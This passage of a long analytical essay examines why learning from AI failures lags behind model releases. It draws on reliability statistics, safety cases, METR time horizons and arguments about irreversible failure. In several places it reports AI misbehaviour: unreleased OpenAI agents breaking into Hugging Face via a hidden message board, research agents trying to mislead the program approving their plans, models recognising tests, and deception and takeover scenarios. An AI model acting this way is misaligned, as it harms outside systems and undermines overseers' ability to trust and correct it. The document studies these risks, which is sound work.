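| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |

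Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between 24 November 2025 and 28 May 2026, about one every two months.

A developer can easily complete 30,000 agent runs in forty days, but it can't yet know whether those runs were free of failures if some failures take months to discover, as they did at several developers in 2026. By the time OpenAI or Anthropic has a trustworthy record for a model, many of the company's customers will be using a different one.

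### What evidence carries over to a retrained model

If the old model's record applied fully to the new one, frequent releases would matter much less, because the developer could add each model's clean runs to those of its predecessors.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how far an assessor can rely on an old system's record when its replacement does the same job in the same conditions. Suppose the old system fails once in 10,000 uses, and the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, the new system's expected failure rate is about 1 percent, or 100 times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 percent chance that the new system is worse, because the assessor has set no limit on how much worse it could be.

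This result is deliberately pessimistic, and a short test would rule out a system that fails every time. In practice, confidence in the improvement matters far more than the length of the old record, so another million clean runs of the old model would hardly change the answer.

Littlewood and colleagues found that an assessor can be too optimistic even when the new system is certain to be at least as good as the old one. The mistake is to start with the old system's estimated reliability and then count the new system's failure-free tests as further evidence.

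Suppose an old model was equally likely to have no fault or a fault that made it fail a tenth of its tasks. A faulty model would pass all 100 tests only about once in 38,000 attempts, so 100 clean tests would almost rule out the fault. Now suppose retraining reduces the failure rate of any fault to one task in 200. The model is no worse than before, but a faulty version would pass all 100 tests about 61 percent of the time, so after 100 clean tests there is still a 38 percent chance that the fault is there.

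Partial fixes of this kind are especially dangerous in AI, because training usually makes a behaviour less common without removing it. A developer that repeats last year's tests on a partly corrected model may find nothing and conclude that the behaviour has gone. The developer should run more tests after such a fix than it needed to find the fault.

A change can also disrupt behaviour that nobody meant to alter, as the GPT-4o update did in 2025. A problem can persist in newer models too, as it did in Anthropic's breaches. Anthropic had not tried to correct that problem because it did not know about it.

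A company's reputation for careful work is only weak evidence that its next product will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method whose n products have all met their safety target. If an assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose first five models were safe would therefore have a six-in-seven chance of making the sixth safe. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes the sixth is as easy to make safe as the other five.

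Evidence carries over to a new model best when it concerns things the developer has not retrained. An offline test environment still has no internet connection when a new model runs in it, although a more capable model may find a weakness that its predecessor missed. Developers can also replay old failures with each new model, as OpenAI did with earlier situations after correcting its long-running model in 2026. If a model passes 300 different replays, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on its failure rate in similar situations. The developer should keep some replays out of training, since a model can learn to pass familiar tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

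### How developers decide that a model is ready

Most leading developers have written policies for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and describes evaluations during training, before release and afterward. When a company releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, which describes the tests, their results and the known risks. Outsiders can then see what the company tested, but the company still chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

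Companies also give some outside testers early access. Their tests are valuable for finding dangerous abilities but provide weak evidence that failures are rare. Suppose a tester has two weeks and can keep 100 agents busy with eight-hour tasks. That allows 4,200 runs, which customers could make in minutes. If none of the tester's runs fails, the failure rate is below about one in 1,400.

OpenAI (2026) bases its decisions about the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. In May it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. Assessments under the new framework cover released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes what the model can do, and must consider an update at least every six months, according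 to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. At the pace of early 2026, six months is long enough for four new models, so the duty to revise after a change matters much more than the regular review.

These arrangements did not last long. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

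### Safety cases and the objections to them

Some researchers want AI developers to make safety cases, as companies in several dangerous industries already do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and describes the debate about using safety cases for frontier AI as still young. A safety case has to state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each, whereas a system card can list test results and leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

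Before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, for example, OpenAI might have had to argue that its agents could not harm outside systems. It could have supported this by showing that the agents had no route to the internet, that they rarely looked for one, and that staff would stop them in time if they found one. But OpenAI did not yet understand the message board, so it could not have made a convincing argument about the agents' behaviour, and this would have been clear before the tests began.

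A safety case made only at public release would come too late for some failures. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an unreleased model. A company could pause training at several points until it had a new safety case, but it would then need evidence about a model that was still changing.

A safety case cannot address a failure that its writers have not imagined. De Havilland could have written a sincere one for the Comet, citing the 18,000 cycles that its test section had survived. Critics would have known from it which test to question, but not that the test was misleading.

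People who write safety cases also want to conclude that the system is safe. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review later found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Independent reviewers can reduce this bias if they have access to the evidence and can refuse approval, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and it still contained those errors.

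A safety case with a long argument can also look stronger than it is. If it depends on three separate assumptions, each 98 percent likely to be true, there is about a 6 percent chance that at least one is false. The case then cannot by itself support a claim of one failure in a million, however good the rest of the evidence is. Littlewood and Strigini recommend stating such assumptions openly and, to be cautious, assuming that the system fails whenever one is wrong. Few AI safety claims could support a very low failure rate under that approach, but a developer could still use it to find the weakest assumption and work on that.

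Developers may object most strongly to the time a safety case takes. If a company releases a model every 40 days, a thorough case could be out of date before reviewers finish reading it. The company can reuse the parts about systems that have not changed, such as its test environment. But the parts about the model need new evidence for each release, so the company would have to release less often or accept weaker evidence.

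## What faster AI progress does to the loop

An investigation of an AI failure can reach the right answer too late, because developers may be using much more capable models by the time it ends. The gap in capability depends on how long the loop takes and how fast the models improve.

### Growth during one loop

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR measures it by giving models software and research tasks and comparing their results with how long people take on the same tasks. METR (2026) put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The doubling time is how long the leading models' time horizon takes to double.

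These two quantities give a simple measure of how far AI moves on while people are still learning from a failure:

growth during one loop = 2^(loop time ÷ doubling time)

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it rises eightfold during a 12-month investigation. The investigation might open when the best model can manage tasks that take a person five hours, and close when the best model can manage tasks that take 40 hours, a full working week.

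The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR has published estimates of 197 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table applies all three to events described earlier.

| Event | Length | Doubling every 197 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release and rollback of the flattering GPT-4o | 5 days | 1.02-fold | 1.03-fold | 1.04-fold |
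| End of the Hugging Face intrusion to the published reports | 44 days | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police until Anthropic told them | 81 days | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| An investigation as long as the Potomac one | 12 months | 3.6-fold | 6.9-fold | 17-fold |
| A grounding as long as the 737 MAX's | 20 months | 9-fold | 25-fold | about 120-fold |

At each of these speeds, the models change little during a rollback but a lot during an investigation on aviation's schedule. By the same formula, to keep growth during one loop below 25 percent, a developer would have to finish the loop within about 63 days at the slowest doubling time, 42 at the middle one and 29 at the fastest.

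Time horizon is a useful measure because a lesson from a model that works for an hour may not cover what a model can do when it works for a week. But it does not measure danger. An eightfold rise does not mean eight times as many failures or eight times as much harm, and a model with a short time horizon can still flatter a vulnerable person into a bad decision.

The numbers are also less exact than they look. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the others. When METR revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its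 current tasks.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that time horizons were about five times shorter at an 80 percent success rate, and that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. But the 80 percent and 50 percent time horizons grew at similar rates. Growth during one loop depends only on the growth rate, so estimates of it are more reliable than any claim about what a particular model can do.

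### More code, thinner review

The loop falls further behind if AI speeds up building more than checking. The best evidence comes from ordinary software companies, where programmers have used AI heavily for long enough that researchers can study the effects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the main program.

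The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimate that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Their baseline model gave a larger increase, and some of their other methods gave smaller ones.

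Human review did not keep up. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. Human reviewers also commented on only about 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent, though they still wrote more reviews with comments in total.

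He and his colleagues found little evidence that quality had suffered. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these short-term measures would miss a security hole that nobody had discovered yet. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

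Studies disagree about whether AI-written changes take longer to approve. At this company, they took about 20 percent longer from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from every agent it examined merged faster on average than those written by people. It suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower. Fast approval can also result from a lack of review. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

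AI developers show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

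A correction helps users only once it reaches them, and AI has sped up releasing code much less than writing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

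| What they counted | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30 percent |

The three generations were tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, the stages that still need people and therefore limit the whole process. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited code would produce only a limited gain in releases.

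They also examined four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. If more apps share the same amount of use, each gets less, so a rare fault in any one of them takes longer to appear, which delays learning from it.

Surveys connect AI more directly with failures. DORA's 2025 survey linked AI use to less stable software. The same link had appeared in 2024, according to RedMonk, when AI use was also associated with slower delivery. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) placed nearly 40 percent of respondents in two groups of teams that were both fast and stable. The surveys rely on people's own accounts of their teams, and the company records that He and colleagues used showed no such loss of stability. The evidence that human review is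 thinning is therefore stronger than the evidence that failures have increased.

### AI that repairs AI

The same tools can speed up learning. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct a model. It covered ten known failures, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

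The agents knew which tests they were trying to improve on but could not see the questions, and the researchers kept one more test secret. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untreated model on the secret test. The methods chosen for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked toward only one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over, which is a warning for developers who judge a fix by a single score.

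Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150 an hour. The comparison favored the agents, because the people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

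Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic trial at Anthropic, where two of the three worked. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had brought its score to 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

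This greatly speeds up one part of the loop, which is finding a correction. A developer that already understands a failure and can measure it could have a promising correction within days. But the agents need a test to work toward, and somebody has to notice the failure before anyone can build that test. An automated researcher could not have started work on a fix for the message board that OpenAI's agents used until somebody recognised the board as a problem.

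Chen and colleagues expect a further limit, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A developer would need many runs of that length to see whether a correction had worked. Capabilities are easier to test, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind them.

A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. The true figure could be higher, because the monitor ran on Opus 4.8, like the agents, and may share their blind spots.

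Automated research could mislead a developer even without deliberate cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest agents may make systematic errors on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer. If people and agents overlook the same errors, a fast loop will lead the developer to believe it has made a model safe when it has not.

AI has helped explain failures too. Hugging Face needed only hours to reconstruct the break-in with a model's help. However, the agents that analysed OpenAI's transcripts made serious mistakes.

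### The steps that AI cannot hurry

Every step of the loop contains some work that a faster computer can shorten and some waiting that it can't.

| Step | Work that AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Searching transcripts and complaints | Users have to run into the failure, and some harms build up over months |
| Stop | Spotting a suspicious action and halting the agent | People who depend on the model need a replacement |
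| Explain | Reading logs and rerunning the model | Other organisations have to hand over records, and staff have to give their accounts |
| Fix | Proposing and trying training methods | Regulators and legislatures have to agree on new rules |
| Prove | Running and grading thousands of trials | A task that lasts a week takes a week, and simulated users differ from real ones |
| Release | Preparing and testing the new version | Customers have to install it, and anyone with downloaded weights can ignore it |

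Suppose it takes 60 days for someone to notice and report a failure, and another 30 to explain it, fix it and test the fix. If AI makes the second part ten times faster, the whole loop shrinks from 90 days to 63. With a doubling time of 131 days, growth during the loop falls from 61 percent to 40 percent.

But the same AI may also speed up the development of new models. If the doubling time shortens to 89 days, growth during the 63-day loop is about 64 percent, slightly more than before, even though the developer finishes the loop in 30 percent less time. This growth depends only on the ratio of loop time to doubling time, and AI can shorten both. Most of the 63 days is detection delay, so further improvement has to come mainly from noticing failures sooner.

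Faster computers help least when institutions cause the delay. The FAA and Congress spent 16 years considering whether to require ADS-B In before the Potomac collision, and faster analysis of radar data would not by itself have made them decide. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures among the institutions that might lag behind rapidly accelerating AI. They also expect that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

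### Is AI progress accelerating?

METR's doubling times suggest that AI progress has sped up. The time horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but about every three months from 2024. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since changing the tasks moved the estimate for the period from 2024 from 109 to 89 days.

A different question is whether AI now improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and work out what it would require. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research, which produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

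- The return to research: how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. They estimate this at about 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms. An improvement in algorithms equivalent to about 2.7 times as much training computation adds roughly 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so this quantity is 6.5.
- The response of research to capability: how much one more point on that index raises research effort. Nobody has measured this well.

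The last quantity would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, whereas evidence from early 2025 showed no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. Reaching 15 percent would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

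The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point.

The calculation is rough, as they acknowledge. It treats all 16 points alike, although the most recent have probably helped research more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. The average over the whole period can therefore be below the threshold even as the current value approaches it.

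There are also reasons to expect progress to slow. Many new algorithms work only with more computing power, which costs money and requires data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. AI may also become very good at improving test scores without learning to make the larger discoveries that would speed up everything else.

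Whichever side of this dispute is right, the feedback loop has a problem at the present speed of AI progress. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it rises sevenfold during a year-long investigation. Further acceleration would make the problem worse.

A better reason for calm is that people and organizations adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If hospitals and banks take years to rely on a new model, regulators can use that time to learn from its early failures. Demirer and colleagues found that use of new apps was flat, which is consistent with slow adoption.

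But slow adoption protects people only from failures that come with widespread use. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Such a failure can happen as soon as the developer builds the model.

### Proposals to slow down

If learning cannot go much faster, developers can make AI progress slower. Making the doubling time twice as long reduces growth during one loop by exactly as much as making the loop half as long. The rise during a 12-month investigation would then be 2.6-fold instead of the current sevenfold. Limiting it to twofold would require a doubling time of a year, which means slowing progress to roughly a third of its recent pace.

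Amodei's proposed capability thresholds would slow progress by blocking models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. They would tie the speed of building to the speed of learning, much as an error budget does for a web team.

Short pauses do much less. Even if every developer had joined OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, it would have prevented only about 6 percent of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. An industry-wide pause of six weeks during a year-long investigation would reduce the rise from 6.9-fold to 5.5-fold, if nobody made up the lost time afterward. A pause is useful for repairing a particular fault, as OpenAI's was, but a slower pace has to last as long as the slow parts of the loop.

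Competition is the most serious obstacle, as it was for Anthropic's pledge to pause. The whole industry's growth is what matters, so a company that slows down alone barely changes it. This supports a rule that binds every leading developer, in more than one country, but such a rule would be much harder to agree on and check than a company's promise.

Slowing down also harms safety in one way, because better models make better automated researchers. That harm is probably modest for now. The agents that Chen and colleagues used ran on a model available since May 2026, and developers have hardly begun to use such agents on the failures they already know about. A slower pace would give them time to do so with existing models. Outside AI research, the harm may not be modest, because patients would get benefits such as new medicines later.

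A rule that blocks models above a certain capability is also hard to enforce, because it requires a measurement that works at that level, and METR's time horizon is least reliable for the strongest models. A developer could reasonably dispute a reading of 20 hours, since METR itself would not vouch for it. Regulators would need longer tasks with properly measured human times before they could enforce such a limit, and timing enough human attempts at a week-long task takes weeks of work.

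## Failures that leave no second attempt

Slower AI progress would give people more time to learn from each failure, but only if they can recover from it. The airline and web industries have recovered from all their failures so far. Some researchers doubt that people will be able to recover from every failure of advanced AI, because a highly capable system with the wrong aims might kill everyone or take control permanently.

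### Trial and error, and its exception

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error against attempts to foresee every danger. He had made much of the case in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that if people may do only what they already know to be safe, they can do nothing new. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and the less people use them, the more faults stay uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because someone can always suggest another way things could go wrong.

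Wildavsky contrasted anticipation (preventing dangers before they appear) with resilience (recovering from them afterward). In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. For example, a reckless airline can go bankrupt while the industry learns from its mistakes.

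Short accepted that people must take some risks to become safer, but thought Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky added up society's gains and losses but paid little attention to who suffered the losses. He also inferred from society's growing safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that some of the improvement in safety came from monitoring public health, which might not have happened without the kind of active government Wildavsky distrusted.

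Wildavsky's rule favours resilience for AI, because nobody can reliably predict how a much more capable system would fail. But a society can't recover from a failure that destroys it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) recognised this exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They described a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, so people would have to anticipate any difficulties they couldn't recover from.

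The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A plane crash may kill everyone aboard, but the aviation industry survives and can learn from it. An existential risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its potential. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for such risks because nobody could learn from the error. People have to identify the danger and pay for prevention before any such disaster has happened.

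This only partly answers Wildavsky's complaint, since someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any invention. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could test that safely, so they had to rely on calculation, which was possible because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training gives a model its aims.

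### How the loop can fail without anyone noticing

The AI researcher John Wentworth developed the argument for AI in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). It concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and it has four steps:

1. People solve most technical problems by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it.
2. If this works for alignment, people will probably correct the problems in time and survive.
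3. So if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that this process broke down.
4. People who want to prevent that should therefore concentrate on the ways it could break down.

Wentworth mentions two well-known ways that a failure can leave no second attempt: a sudden jump in capability, and a model that behaves well to deceive its developers. He spends most of the essay on simpler ways.

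Developers may hide problems from themselves. Suppose a manager pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages reach her screen. They can repair the software or stop it from reporting errors, and stopping the reports is often easier. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the answers they like more common. The training corrects faults that people see and can reward those they overlook, even in a weak model with no intention to deceive. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users had a fault of this kind, but OpenAI's staff recognised it within days, so other people can still notice a fault that users like.

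Wentworth considers the obvious objection that companies constantly reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity is still here. He answers that wiping out humanity was very hard with 20th-century technology.

Developers may also not know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. He never asks whether people could easily turn it into a bomb, and testing the generator does not prompt him to ask. Asking an AI which questions to ask helps only if people can judge its answer. If one adviser tells a medieval lord that a strange powder will explode, and another says it will let him see distant places, the lord does not know enough chemistry to tell who is right. He could find out by mixing the powder himself, but an explosion could injure him.

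Other harms take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a short laboratory test could not have shown what it would do to people over decades.

Finally, developers may get only what they measure. In a passage Wentworth quotes, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, gives the example of a campaigner who can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to see, while Bob can't use trial and error to learn whether electing Alice would produce the society he wants. Similarly, a police force can improve its figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. As a system gets better at raising a score, it matters more whether the score still reflects what people care about.

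These examples show that the feedback loop can fail, but not how often it will. Leaded petrol did great harm, but people eventually traced the harm to the lead and removed it. Wentworth's conclusion about extinction follows only if the problem stays hidden until it is too late to recover.

Readers of the essay objected that iteration works to varying degrees, because technical fields differ in how soon they get feedback, how clear it is and how many attempts they can make. They added that researchers can make a hard problem easier to iterate on, for example by building a small version in which they can check proposed solutions. They also saw little point in concentrating on situations where iteration fails if nothing else works there either. Much of this is compatible with Wentworth's argument, since exposing hidden problems is one way to make iteration work again. But the objection changes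 the practical question from whether developers can iterate to how much they can learn before a failure becomes irreversible.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". By this he meant the first time a system operates at a level where misalignment would kill everyone. He thought people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries to discover which ideas worked.

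Yudkowsky pointed out that developers cannot train a lethal system by letting it kill people and then marking the result as wrong. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. But a more capable system has options that its predecessors lacked, so new problems may appear and fixed ones may return. Deliberately deceiving developers, for example, requires a certain level of ability. Yudkowsky guessed that about half of the problems might first arise only after systems had started to deceive.

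Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. For this to be enough, Yudkowsky argued, they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared. They would also have limited time, because he expected five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first.

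In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI had a good chance of disempowering humanity irreversibly, and that alignment had to work on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is also critical, but she has practised many of the same skills beforehand.

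Christiano argued that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test whether they understand what happens inside an AI system. He also rejected the idea of a single leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training as capability gradually rises. He expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous.

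Christiano thought the point about deception made less difference than Yudkowsky supposed. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the other hidden problems, and if they don't, those problems hardly matter because the deceptive system is already fatal.

Christiano worried more about institutions. Developers can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. An airline with a dangerous aircraft loses passengers and permission to fly, but a company whose model would misbehave only after gaining much more power might have no unhappy customers today. He concluded that people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer some of the largest questions.

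Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement compares the problem to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town because the residents can still stop him, so his behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

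In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a forum discussion of the book, an alignment researcher answered that there would be a long series of Bobs, each with a slightly larger job than the last, and that people would see larger and larger failures along the way. He thought it very unlikely that every model would hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If the series ended in disaster, it would be because humanity had missed all of its many chances.

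Other participants replied that developers often patch individual failures without addressing the underlying problem. They added that even a monitor improved after many earlier failures is not really tested until a model can take over. They seem right that gradual progress does not remove this last untested step, but it may make the step much smaller, as Christiano argued.

### A careful attempt to iterate

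*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) takes up the dispute with a more specific case, an imaginary AI called Yunna who is roughly as capable as a team of a thousand very intelligent people. Yunna is approximately corrigible, so she usually accepts correction and shutdown, but her training contained mistakes. Her developers read her reasoning, examine her internal workings and set traps to see whether she misbehaves when she thinks nobody is watching. The question is whether her developers could gradually make her fully corrigible.

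The essay's answer is that the plan would be reckless and would probably fail, but that nobody can know it would fail. It groups the dangers and gives each a rough chance of causing disaster: 25 percent for a jump in capability, 50 percent for deception, and 70 percent for the team's own confusion about what it wants. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11 percent

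The inputs are guesses, and the essay presents them as thinking out loud. Multiplying them is still useful because it shows how several manageable dangers combine into a large one. Even if the team cut each danger to 10 percent, its chance of success would be only 73 percent.

A critic replied that training can reward Yunna for appearing to search her own mind for bad intentions, but cannot directly reward the search itself. The essay's author compared this to an algebra test. A correct answer might come from cheating or a memorised trick, but harder questions and closer supervision make real understanding more likely. The critic thought this method fails in practice because people who measure a substitute often misunderstand how it relates to what they care about.

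A teacher can set harder algebra questions because she knows algebra and has seen many students who understood it and many who did not. Nobody has seen an AI system that is both far more capable than people and known to be safe, so there is nothing to check the test against. The test still provides some evidence, since a model that often fails it is clearly not ready.

### Do weaker models predict stronger ones?

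In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. All three have a stake because they are defending their own company's AI work against critics, but asking for evidence is fair. Much of the dispute depends on whether the failures of weaker models predict those of stronger ones, which developers can already partly test.

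| Question | Evidence that weaker models are a good guide | Evidence that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Do serious failures have milder forerunners? | Earlier models show the same fault less often or with less harm | A serious fault appears in a new model and careful searches find no trace of it in older ones |
| Do remedies keep working? | A correction developed on a weak model works about as well on a strong one | The correction works less well as models improve, or only hides the fault |
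| Do tests stay honest? | Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in real use | Stronger models recognise tests more often and behave differently in them |

Some research described earlier supports the hopeful view, because corrections that automated researchers found on a small model also worked on somewhat larger ones. Anthropic's breaches also had a precursor, although nobody found it in time.

Other results suggest the opposite. Anthropic's transcript monitor did far worse on Mythos 5 than on Opus 4.7, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The monitor comparison doesn't settle the question because it involves very few incidents. Nor does the correction that carried over, because the two models were much closer in size than a present-day model and a superintelligence would be.

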